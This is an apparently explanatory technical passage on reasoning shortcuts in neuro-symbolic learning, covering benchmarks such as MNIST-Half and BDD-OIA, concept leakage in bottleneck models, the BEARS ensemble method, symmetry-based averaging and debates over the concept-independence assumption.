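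The figure of 43% is what a model would score if it read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly, as both of the task's shortcuts do. This assumes that the dataset contains seven ordered pairs equally often (0+0, and the other three training sums in both orders), as its size suggests. Six of the 14 digits in those pairs are a 0 or a 1. The same calculation for the 18 pairs that do not occur in training gives 14 digits out of 36, or 39%, which matches DeepProbLog's accuracy on them. The models therefore seem to have learned complete shortcuts, rather than just being bad at recognising handwriting.

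On those unseen pairs, label accuracy falls almost to zero and label ECE rises to between 0.92 and 0.95, although the concepts are about as accurate as before. In training, the misreadings cancelled out. A model that reads 2 as 3 and 3 as 2 gets 2+3 right, but if it also reads 4 as 3, it will answer 5 for 3+4. Under either shortcut, 1+1 is the only unseen sum the model still gets right. The labels were well calibrated only on the sums used in training.

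### When the rules and the data settle the concepts

To find out in advance whether a task has shortcuts, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the task as a puzzle. The unknowns are the values the model assigns to each kind of image, and the training labels are the constraints. The task has no shortcuts if the intended solution is the only one.

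Their analysis concentrates on one-to-one mappings, in which no two kinds of image share a value. For these, they prove that a solution can be unique only if swapping two concept values never turns one valid solution into another. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting 0 as one more than 2. Swapping any two values violates a constraint, but adding one to all three gives another valid solution. General conditions that guarantee a unique solution are still unknown.

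Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative solution is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, but every known method for proving that there are none requires a search that can grow exponentially with the size of the task. On the standard benchmarks, the search took less than a second.

| Task | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
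|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 35 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The training sums that Marconato and colleagues list for MNIST-Even-Odd allow 35 incorrect readings of the digits, not the 49 they gave. The even digits appear in 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8. Choosing a reading for 4 fixes the other four even digits, and six choices keep all five between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six possible readings, so there are 36 combinations, one of which is correct.

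The one-to-one shortcut on this task gets every training sum right while getting every digit wrong. It maps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and it maps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Requiring different digits to get different values removes both shortcuts on MNIST-Half, but it does not exclude this one.

The BDD-OIA figure is less certain. The search stopped at 10,000 solutions and used a few made-up examples instead of the real training set. The real data might rule out some of the shortcuts. Still, the figure suggests that the rules constrain the concepts very loosely.

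On some tasks, label performance does support the concepts. Marconato and colleagues review a theorem for predictors that calculate the label probability as a sum over concept assignments. If a task has no shortcuts that map each assignment to a single other one, then any extractor that reaches the highest possible label likelihood must have learned the right concepts. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training. A related guarantee for finite data covers extractors that read each item separately. The number of examples it requires grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the concept error and $k$ is the number of items behind each label. With two digits per sum, cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many examples.

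### Annotating the concepts

All of this assumes that training responds only to the label. Annotating the concepts and penalising mistakes in them removes that assumption, and sometimes very little annotation is enough. On MNIST-Half, annotating the 2s rules out both shortcuts, since each of them reads 2 as something else.

Galván-López and colleagues tried this on MNIST-Even-Odd with one labelled image for each of the ten digits. Their baseline method searches among the pairs of digits that fit each sum, guided only by the network's own predictions, and got 27% of the digits right. Their new method also compares each image with the labelled examples and got 96% right, even though the test pairs combined odd and even digits in ways that never occurred in training. Another method using the same labelled examples got 85% right, and giving the baseline more candidate pairs did not help, so the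 labelled examples probably account for most of the gain. The experiment did not measure whether the remaining errors came with lower confidence.

Digits are a favourable case because one network can read each digit separately, and a 7 looks much the same whatever is next to it. Marconato and colleagues warn that an extractor that takes in a whole scene may fit the annotated combinations of concepts and get the rest wrong. In the worst case, excluding every shortcut would require annotating every possible combination. In their overview, concept annotation prevented all shortcuts on the digit tasks and on two sets of synthetic scenes, but not on BDD-OIA. Similarly, when Takemura and colleagues added correct concept values one at a time until no shortcuts were left, MNIST-Half needed one and BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each of its concepts.

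### Leakage under joint training

Concept bottleneck models usually have annotations for every training image, so they might seem safe. But many of them train the extractor and the inference layer jointly, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept annotations count. When $\lambda$ is small, training shapes the concept scores mainly to help with the label. Suppose two species both have red wings. The extractor could output 0.7 for "red wing" on one and 0.9 on the other, and the inference layer could use the difference to tell them apart. This is leakage, and it makes the scores useless as confidence. The 0.7 is no longer an estimate of how likely the wing is to be red, because it partly identifies the species.

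Unlike a reasoning shortcut, leakage involves no fixed rules that the concepts must satisfy. The inference layer and the extractor learn together, so they can end up with almost any encoding, regardless of what the concepts are named.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) devised a test for this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several models independently on the same concepts and labels, then connect one model's extractor to another's inference layer. Label accuracy should hardly change if "red wing" means the same thing in both models, but should fall if each model has its own encoding. As a further check, they feed the annotated concepts directly into each inference layer.

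The researchers trained five models on CUB with $\lambda = 1$. The models identified the species correctly 70.7% of the time with their own inference layers and 70.2% of the time with one another's. Their concept predictions matched the annotations 95.7% of the time. The inference layers also depended on the identity of each concept. They were almost always right when given the annotated concepts, but their accuracy dropped to 0.5% when the researchers shuffled the concepts' identities, the same as guessing among 200 species.

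The other experiment used synthetic images, each containing one circle, square or triangle. Ten yes-or-no concepts describe the object's shape, colour, size and position, and the label is one of five classes based on shape and colour. Here the researchers gradually reduced the weight on the annotations.

| $\lambda$ | Label accuracy, own inference layer | Label accuracy, another model's layer | Concept agreement with annotations | Label accuracy from annotated concepts |
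|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At the lowest weight, the models still classify nearly every image correctly, but swapping reduces their accuracy to about 20%, the level expected from guessing among five classes. The concept agreement is 51.6%, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe as chance level for yes-or-no concepts. An extractor that always answered "no" would agree with more of the annotations, 60%, because every image has exactly four of the ten properties.

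The proposed remedy, reliability-aware training, starts by training one extractor with five inference layers at once. It sets a random 20% of the concept scores to zero for each layer. This keeps the layers different, so an encoding that suits only one of them does little to reduce the average error. A further stage adds a penalty when the label depends heavily on unreliable concepts, meaning those that the extractor often gets wrong on held-out images or those on which separately trained extractors disagree.

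At $\lambda = 0.1$, training with several inference layers raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, and adding the penalty raised it to 50.5%. The penalty's gain is tiny compared with the standard deviation across swapped pairs, which is more than 20 percentage points. Concept agreement rose only to 62.3%, barely better than always answering "no", so the extractors became more alike without getting much closer to the named concepts. On CUB, the full procedure lowered label accuracy from 70.7% to 69.2%. Giving the annotations more weight works far better, at least when they are available and accurate.

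### What annotation leaves open

Annotating concepts resolves this problem for those concepts, provided the annotations have enough weight in training. They add evidence about the concepts themselves, but label accuracy is still no better a guide to the concepts. The annotations must also be correct for each image, which the swapping test can't check because it misses any error that all the extractors share.

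That matters for the reassuring result on CUB, because the study used species-level concept values. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues suggests that some extractors infer attributes from the species. Such extractors would be just as interchangeable as ones that looked at each wing and beak. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez raise a related problem. If wings always appear against a blue background, an extractor may learn to use the background as evidence of a wing, even if its training annotations are good.

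Training on concept annotations does not ensure sensible confidence either. In one CUB test image, the model misclassified a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird, as a Shiny Cowbird. The five extractors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, although all five had trained on the same kind of annotations with the same weight. Whatever colour the legs are, at least two extractors gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.97. Someone with only the third model would see 0.97 and have no sign that another training run could have produced 0.03.

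Even a model with a fully annotated training set therefore needs a separate test of its confidence in the concepts. Where annotating the training set would cost too much, a more modest goal is to make the model uncertain about concepts that the labels do not determine, which BEARS is designed to do.

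## Making a model uncertain about concepts the data cannot settle

When the labels and rules allow several readings of a concept, a model can spread its probability over those readings instead of committing to one. This is shortcut awareness. In the paper that introduced BEARS, Marconato and colleagues set three requirements for it:

- The model should be accurate and confident about concepts that no reasoning shortcut affects, and should have low confidence in the rest.
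- Its labels should stay accurate.
- It should not need costly concept annotations.

The hard part is making the model uncertain without using annotations, because the training data doesn't mark which concepts the shortcuts affect. BEARS identifies these concepts by comparing models that all get the labels right but predict different concepts.

### From maximum uncertainty to a mixture of maps

The derivation starts with the set $\Theta^*$ of all models that get the labels right. From this set, it picks the model that is least certain about the concepts:

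$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta^*} H\big(p_\theta(C \mid G)\big).$$

Here $G$ is the true concept assignment of an image, $C$ is the predicted one, and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, averaged over the true assignments. If only one assignment leads to the correct label, every model in $\Theta^*$ must predict it, so there is no uncertainty to add. If several assignments lead to the correct label, the entropy is highest when the model divides its probability equally among them.

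Nobody can maximise this directly without knowing $G$, so the next step rewrites the problem in terms of the maps $\alpha$ from true to predicted assignments. Suppose that each image has exactly one true assignment and that the rules give each assignment exactly one label. Marconato and colleagues prove that the concept predictions of any model in $\Theta^*$ are then a weighted average of maps that each get every label right:

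$$p(C \mid G) = \sum_{\alpha} \omega_\alpha\, \mathbb{1}\{C = \alpha(G)\}, \qquad \omega_\alpha \ge 0, \quad \sum_\alpha \omega_\alpha = 1.$$

A model that is certain of one shortcut puts all its weight on a single map. Training can make it less certain only by spreading that weight over maps that disagree.

In the driving example, let map A report both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and let map B report both as "pedestrian". Both maps read green lights correctly. For an image that shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, an equal mixture gives these results:

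| | Green light | Red light | Pedestrian | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Map B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An image of a red light without a pedestrian produces the same rows, so the mixture confuses the two as much as its parts do, but no longer with certainty.

The two values of 0.5 are not independent, since the mixture always predicts one of the two concepts. A program therefore has to apply the rules to each map's output and then average the resulting labels. *Moose* (2026), which adds BEARS to a system that learns concepts under ontology rules, describes averaging the members' probabilities for each concept separately. If a program treated those averages as independent when applying the stopping rule, the probability of "stop" would drop from 1 to 0.75.

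This mixture is also less uncertain than it could be. Six assignments mean "stop", and spreading the probability equally over all six gives an entropy of 1.79, compared with 0.69 for the mixture of A and B. Red light and pedestrian would then each have a probability of 0.67, and green light would have 0.5 because the stopping rule does not settle whether there is a green light either.

### Training extractors to disagree

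BEARS builds the mixture as an ensemble, a group of concept extractors whose predictions it averages. If each extractor learns a different map, the average is a mixture of maps. In theory, reaching the maximum entropy might take as many extractors as there are maps that get the labels right. The paper puts the number of shortcuts on BDD-OIA at $7^{21} \cdot 57^{114} \cdot 280^{280}$, or about $10^{903}$. In practice, Marconato and colleagues used five extractors on the MNIST tasks and 20 on BDD-OIA, all weighted equally.

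The training objective comes from an identity for the entropy of an average. For $K$ extractors with predictions $p_i$, weights $\lambda_i$ and average $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) + H(p_i)\Big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same. The ensemble's uncertainty is thus the disagreement among its members plus the uncertainty within each of them. BEARS trains the members one at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Member $t$ maximises

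$$\log p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\theta_t}(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_{\theta_j}(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_{\theta_t}(C \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the training data.

- The log-likelihood of the correct label keeps the new member accurate.
- The divergence term is larger when the new member's concepts differ from the ensemble's average. The average includes the new member, which caps the term at $\log t$.
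- The entropy term is larger when the new member is itself unsure of the concepts.

Suppose the first member has learned map A, which predicts a red light on an image of a pedestrian. On that image, the divergence for the second member is 0 if it also predicts a red light and 0.69 if it predicts a pedestrian. Once the ensemble contains both A and B, the divergence for a third member is 0.41 if it repeats either map's prediction and 1.10 if it predicts something new, such as both concepts at once.

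The label term keeps the members from disagreeing about concepts that the data settle. On MNIST-Half, reading the digit 0 as any other digit gives the wrong answer for 0+0. The penalty for a wrong label can grow without limit, while the gain from disagreeing is bounded, so the members should still agree on 0.

Marconato and colleagues found that the members tend to converge on a single shortcut when the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are too low, and may fit the labels less well when they are too high. They set $\gamma_2$ to 0 on the MNIST tasks because the entropy term made almost no difference there. On BDD-OIA they used a weight of 1 for entropy and only 0.1 for disagreement. Some of the improvement on BDD-OIA may therefore come from making each member less certain rather than from finding different shortcuts.

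The paper's pseudocode adds both terms to a loss, which training would normally minimise, so implementing it as written would pull the members together. The objective above has the correct signs.

### Results against other ways of reducing overconfidence

Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with four general methods. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout switches off random units in a trained network and averages the results. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model predicts a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single score. The table shows concept ECE for DeepProbLog.

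| Method | MNIST-Half, training sums | MNIST-Half, unseen sums | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| with MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| with Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| with probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| with deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| with BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The BDD-OIA column uses the original scoring code. After the correction, the drop for BEARS is from 0.39 to 0.16. The other methods have no corrected figures here, so their ranking on BDD-OIA is less certain than their ranking on MNIST-Half.

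Label accuracy on MNIST-Half was 98% without BEARS and 99% with it, which meets the second requirement. Label calibration on the training sums got slightly worse, as ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09. Because 99% of the labels were right, an error of that size means the model had become underconfident. On unseen sums, where nearly all the labels were wrong, label ECE fell from 0.92 to 0.39.

That last benefit depends on the predictor. With Semantic Loss, BEARS reduced concept ECE on unseen sums from 0.88 to 0.37, but label ECE only from 0.95 to 0.75. In that predictor, a separate network produces the label from the concept scores, so uncertainty about the concepts does not necessarily carry over to the label.

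MC dropout and the Laplace approximation give weak results because each shortcut is a separate peak in the likelihood, and both methods sample only networks close to one trained network. The sampled networks differ in detail but all use the same shortcut, so the methods miss the others.

Ordinary deep ensembles can reach several peaks, since each network starts from different random weights. But these random starts don't take the rules into account, and networks with different weights can still learn the same concepts. If all five networks classify a 2 as a 3, their average does too, with the same certainty. For Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half, a deep ensemble reduced concept ECE only from 0.70 to 0.69, while BEARS reduced it to 0.36.

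BEARS takes longer to train than plain DeepProbLog. On MNIST-Half, its fifth ensemble member needed 0.073 seconds per batch, compared with 0.011 for DeepProbLog, and the members have to be trained in sequence. According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, a later method based on diffusion models uses a single extractor and matches or improves on the calibration of BEARS.

### What an aware ensemble still gets wrong

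BEARS does little to make the predicted concepts more accurate. On MNIST-Half, concept accuracy is 43% with or without it. On MNIST-Even-Odd, it raises DeepProbLog's concept accuracy from 1% to only 5%, although it lowers concept ECE from 0.81 to 0.25.

An ECE of 0.37 on MNIST-Half is still large. Three readings of the digits fit the training sums. A model that divided its probability equally among these readings would be certain of every 0 and 1, and would split its probability for each 2, 3 and 4 equally among three values. If it broke these ties at random, its ECE would be about 0. Even if it chose a wrong digit every time, its ECE would be only 0.19, because 2, 3 and 4 make up 57% of the digits. The comparison is rough because the published ECEs on this task seem too high overall, but BEARS probably remains well short of full awareness.

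Song and Hoehndorf (2026) reran BEARS with one member and with three in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. Their version of BDD-OIA has six concepts and a single stop-or-forward label. MNIST-Add uses all pairs of digits, and MNLogic applies a logical formula to three binary digits.

| Task | Concept ECE, one member | Concept ECE, three members | Concept F1, one member | Concept F1, three members |
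|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 0.326 | 0.184 | 0.330 | 0.291 |
| MNIST-Half | 0.233 | 0.118 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| MNIST-Add | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.240 |
| MNLogic | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.728 | 0.521 |

The starting value of 0.233 on MNIST-Half is much lower than the original 0.69 because Song and Hoehndorf treat each digit as five yes-or-no concepts. A model that is certain of a wrong digit gets two of those five concepts wrong. With 57% of the digits wrong, its ECE should be 0.57 × 0.4 = 0.23, very close to the reported value. The rerun is therefore good evidence that BEARS cuts overconfidence about in half on this task. MNLogic is the exception, and it matters for whether awareness is the right goal.

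An ensemble can also miss shortcuts. If two members both get the labels right but disagree about a concept, the labels do not settle that concept. If all members agree, the labels may settle it, or training may have failed to find an alternative. Low uncertainty from BEARS is therefore weaker evidence than high uncertainty. The ensemble doesn't need to contain all $10^{903}$ shortcuts on BDD-OIA, since a few members can disagree about many concepts at once. But nothing guarantees that 20 members will disagree about every concept the labels leave unsettled.

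Extra knowledge can remove some of the ambiguity. Song and Hoehndorf add rules that make some concept assignments less likely without forbidding them. On MNIST-Add, a rule about the order of the two digits, which the sum does not determine, raised concept F1 from 0.26 to 0.50. But the resulting model was still overconfident about the concepts it got wrong, and its ECE of 0.176 was no better than that of a single BEARS member. Marconato and colleagues recommend making a model uncertain about the concepts affected by any shortcuts that remain after every practical remedy has been tried. That uncertainty can also guide the choice of what to annotate.

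### The same target from symmetry

In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) derive the equal division of probability without maximising entropy. They consider every reversible remapping of the concepts that leaves all labels unchanged, such as swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" under the stopping rule. These remappings form a group, meaning that undoing one or applying two in succession gives another remapping in the same collection.

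If neither the rules nor the data distinguish two concept assignments, swapping their names should not change the model's probabilities. The probabilities stay the same under every such swap only if the model gives equal probability to all assignments that the swaps can turn into one another. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf proved this step in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

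The argument also gives a way to correct a trained model. If the group contains $N$ relabellings $r$, rename the model's predictions according to each one and then take the average:

$$p_{\text{avg}}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} p\big(r(c) \mid x\big).$$

In their main experiment, a network reads a digit from 0 to 5, but the label shows only whether the digit is 0, belongs to {1, 2} or belongs to {3, 4, 5}. Suppose the network is given a 4 and outputs 0.98 for 3 and 0.01 each for 4 and 5. Averaging over all ways to rename 3, 4 and 5 gives each a probability of one third. The total for the three digits is still 1, so the predicted label does not change. This averaging requires no ensemble or further training.

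| Method | Label accuracy | ECE on the digit 0 | ECE on the digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| The same network, averaged over relabellings | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| BEARS, best setting | 99.7% | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| BEARS, stronger push to disagree | 67.8% | 0.656 | 0.185 |

The comparison favors the averaging method, which receives the correct group in advance, while BEARS has to learn the ambiguity through training. The scoring also counts a tie among three digits as one third correct, so equal probabilities get an ECE near 0 almost by construction. The version of BEARS in this experiment compares each new member only with the earlier ones, which removes the cap on the divergence and may help explain why the stronger setting damaged the labels so much.

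The researchers also tested incorrect groups. Treating 0, 1 and 2 as interchangeable lowered label accuracy to 83.5%, yet the ECE on the digits 1 to 5 was 0.009, lower than with the correct group. Calibration therefore can't show whether the group is correct, but a fall in label accuracy can reveal a group that merges too much. A group that is too small doesn't lower label accuracy, but it leaves the model overconfident about some of the digits.

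The method also covers only reversible relabellings. Both shortcuts on MNIST-Half give two different digits the same value, so they are not reversible. The only reversible relabelling that preserves every training sum leaves all the digits unchanged, so averaging over it would not change an overconfident model. BEARS can represent non-reversible shortcuts because its members need not be relabelled copies of one another. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested their method only on small digit tasks, so we don't know how it would work on tasks like BDD-OIA.

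### When awareness and calibration part

Marconato and colleagues call their first requirement "calibration", but they don't use the word in its usual sense of confidence matching accuracy. They define a concept assignment as affected by shortcuts if at least two maps that get every label right disagree about it. This depends on the task, not on what a particular model has learned, so even a model that happened to learn the intended concepts would have to be uncertain about those affected by shortcuts.

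In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor 20 times on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. The label says whether the two digits differ, so a model that swaps 0 and 1 still gets every label right. All 20 runs learned the labels, but eleven learned the swap and nine learned the correct digits. Each of those nine models is confident and right, so its concept ECE is close to 0. Making it uncertain about the digits would replace its correct answers with a choice between two equally likely ones.

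The MNLogic result looks like the same effect, in which pushing members away from a correct reading makes their concepts less accurate. Plain DeepProbLog had an average concept F1 of 0.78 on that task, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across ten runs, which suggests that some runs had found the intended concepts. Moving from one BEARS member to three lowered concept F1 from 0.73 to 0.52 and raised ECE from 0.14 to 0.18. The rise in ECE is small compared with the variation between runs, but the drop in F1 is harder to dismiss.

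However, the data did not justify the nine correct models' certainty, because the other eleven models fitted the same kind of data equally well. Anyone who trains one model and believes its digits will be right in about 45% of runs, while the model's confidence is close to 100% every time. Calibration is a property of groups, and across all twenty runs the certainty is badly miscalibrated. Only someone with concept annotations could identify the nine correct models, so users without annotations seem to have a convincing reason to prefer the aware model.

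It is a reason for doubt, but not specifically for equal probabilities. On MNIST-Half, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor five times each, and the concept accuracies suggest that all 15 runs learned a shortcut. If training were equally likely to produce each of the three readings, that would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Training evidently favours some readings, so a probability of one third is too high for the correct reading on this task, and it would be too low on a task where training favours the intended concepts.

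Calibration also depends on how often each concept occurs. Suppose 90% of the "stop" images show only a red light and 10% show only a pedestrian. The mixture of maps A and B gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 on all of them. This reflects the confusion between the two concepts, but it is 0.4 higher than the actual frequency of pedestrians in these images.

A small imbalance in an ensemble can greatly increase its ECE. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained 20 networks on a similar task, in which the concepts are whether each of two digits is odd and the label is whether exactly one of them is. Again, 55% of the networks learned the swapped concepts. An ordinary ensemble of all 20 gives the swapped answer a probability of about 0.55. That is close to maximum uncertainty, but the slightly more probable answer is nearly always wrong, and the ensemble's ECE was 0.53. One subset of ten networks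 happened to split evenly and had an ECE of 0.005.

A model that has learned nothing can also have a low ECE. In the same experiments, one training method drove every concept probability to 0.5. The model's ECE of 0.016 and near-maximum entropy looked just like those of a properly aware model, but its label accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A test of awareness therefore has to measure label accuracy as well.

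On the zeros-and-ones task, a single annotated digit would distinguish the nine correct models from the eleven swapped ones. After that, keeping the probabilities at 0.5 would discard what the model had learned.

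## Why separate probabilities for each concept are not enough

A single ordinary concept extractor usually can't spread its probability over competing interpretations of the concepts, so BEARS averages several extractors. The limitation comes from treating concepts as conditionally independent given the image. Most neuro-symbolic predictors output one probability per concept and multiply them, so for a given image, learning the value of one concept never changes the probability of another.

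Treating concepts as independent saves a lot of computation. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, an extractor that assumes independence outputs 21 probabilities, while an unrestricted distribution over all assignments needs about 2.1 million. Independence also lets systems like DeepProbLog calculate label probabilities efficiently from compiled rules.

Treating concepts as independent is often harmless. Pedestrians and red lights may tend to occur together, and an independent extractor can reflect this by giving both a high probability on the same images. If the extractor is certain of every concept, multiplying its probabilities gives one assignment a probability of 1 and all others 0, so no information is lost. Multiplying becomes a problem when several concepts are uncertain and their values are linked. Suppose a lorry hides a traffic light that must be either red or green. A probability of 0.5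 is reasonable for each colour, but multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that both lights are on and 0.25 that neither is.

### Two digits that an independent model must be certain about

The clearest example is the exclusive-or (XOR) task of van Krieken and colleagues, where the label is 1 if two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, differ and 0 if they match. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right. Given images of a 0 and a 1, a model that accounts for this shortcut should give a probability of 0.5 to the pair (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0).

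Each digit then has a 0.5 probability of being a 1. But an independent model stores only those two probabilities, and multiplying them gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of 0.25.

| Pair | Label | Shortcut-aware model | Independent model, 0.5 for each digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
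| Total for the correct label, 1 | | 1 | 0.5 |

No other pair of numbers solves the problem. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1, the wrong label gets a probability of

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Neither term can be negative, so the total is 0 only if both terms are 0. That requires one digit to have a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. An independent model that is certain of the correct label must therefore also be certain of the digits, even though the data don't favour one reading over the other.

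Training pushes the model towards this certainty because it lowers the loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the correct label has a probability of 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.01$, the loss is 0.02. In the experiment where eleven of 20 runs learned the swapped digits, the average concept ECE was 0.55, as one would expect if it were about 0 in nine runs and about 1 in the other eleven.

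MNIST-Half has the same conflict. For images of a 2 and a 3, the readings that fit the training sums are (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). A model that gave each of these a probability of one third would assign probability 1 to the correct sum, 5. If it instead kept separate probabilities for each digit, the first digit would be equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and the second equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The probability of the correct sum would then fall to one third, because only three of the nine combinations add up to 5.

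### The impossibility theorem

Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each image has exactly one true concept assignment and that the rules give every assignment exactly one label. They allow the extractor to be any function from images to separate concept probabilities, so the theorem still holds with a larger network or more data.

The confusion set of a true assignment contains every assignment that the correct reading or a shortcut turns it into. A shortcut-aware model must give some probability to every assignment in this set and none to any other. By the theorem, an independent model can do this only if, for every true assignment in the data, some concepts have the same value throughout the confusion set and the remaining concepts take every possible combination of values.

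In the driving example, the stopping rule doesn't use the green light, so if the possible readings of an image differ only on whether there is a green light, an independent extractor can give "green light" a probability of 0.5 and still be certain of the label. But suppose an image of a pedestrian can be read as either "red light only" or "pedestrian only". The confusion set contains these two assignments but not "both" or "neither", so no independent extractor can represent it. Considering all the shortcuts doesn't help, because the confusion set then contains all six assignments that mean "stop", and with three yes-or-no concepts an independent extractor can only represent sets of 1, 2, 4 or 8 assignments.

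An independent extractor can therefore be uncertain about a concept that the rules ignore, but not about which of two concepts explains the label.

A stricter theorem concerns whether a model can represent every weighting of the assignments in a confusion set, such as 90% for one and 10% for another. An independent model can do this if and only if each confusion set contains a single assignment or two assignments that differ in just one concept. Neither theorem applies to BEARS, because an average of independent extractors is generally not independent.

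### Does independence cause the problem?

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disputed an earlier paper's argument that assuming independence biases training towards certainty. They used a traffic light with a red lamp and a green lamp, each represented by an image of a 1 if it was on or a 0 if it was off. The label recorded whether at most one lamp was on. A DeepProbLog model that treated the lamps as independent learned to read both almost perfectly from 3,200 labelled pairs. It failed only when the researchers removed the examples with both lamps on, after which it predicted that both lamps were off for every input. They concluded that the missing examples, not the independence assumption, had caused the bias.

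Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no reasoning shortcuts. The only pair that breaks the rule is (1, 1), so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from those examples and then learn to recognise a 0 from the remaining pairs. Their theorem doesn't predict a failure here, and their own independent model also identified the lamps correctly, with a concept ECE of 0.002.

Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that DeepProbLog can express any probability distribution because it extends a Turing-complete language. This is true, but the programmer has to add random choices to the program, such as a hidden coin toss that decides between two readings of the digits, and the standard benchmark programs don't include any. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) similarly describes independence as a modelling choice and says the shortcut results are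 relevant to systems that make that choice.

A model that treats concepts as independent can still learn the concepts that the labels determine, but it cannot express most kinds of uncertainty about those the labels leave undetermined.

However, removing independence is not enough to produce that uncertainty. Faronius and Dos Martires trained a joint model with one output for each of the four lamp combinations, and it gave most of its probability to a single valid combination, whichever valid input it received. Raising the total probability of the valid combinations increases the probability of the most probable one fastest, so a small random advantage at the start of training tends to grow.

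To prevent this, van Krieken and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that favours an even split. If $\mathcal{C}_y$ is the set of assignments that give the correct label, the new loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_y|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_y} \log p(c \mid x).$$

It becomes infinite if any of these assignments has a probability of 0. They tested both losses on three kinds of model, including an autoregressive model, which predicts the first digit and then uses that value to predict the second.

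| Model and loss | Traffic light, concept accuracy | Traffic light, concept ECE | XOR, concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Independent, even-split loss | 46% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Joint, usual loss | 69% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Joint, even-split loss | 76% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive, even-split loss | 89% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

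With the usual loss, the autoregressive model is as badly calibrated on XOR as the independent one, even though it can represent the right distribution. The even-split loss fixes most of this miscalibration, but it also makes the model less certain on the traffic-light task, where the labels determine the digits. Choosing the better loss therefore requires knowing whether the task has shortcuts.

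The independent model still fails with the even-split loss. On XOR, it minimizes this loss by giving each digit a probability of 0.5 regardless of the image, and its label accuracy was 51%. Its ECE of 0.29 is odd, because a constant 0.5 that is right 46% of the time should have an ECE of about 0.04. The experiment used the ECE code from BEARS, so the table's small differences deserve little weight.

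### Filling in the concepts step by step

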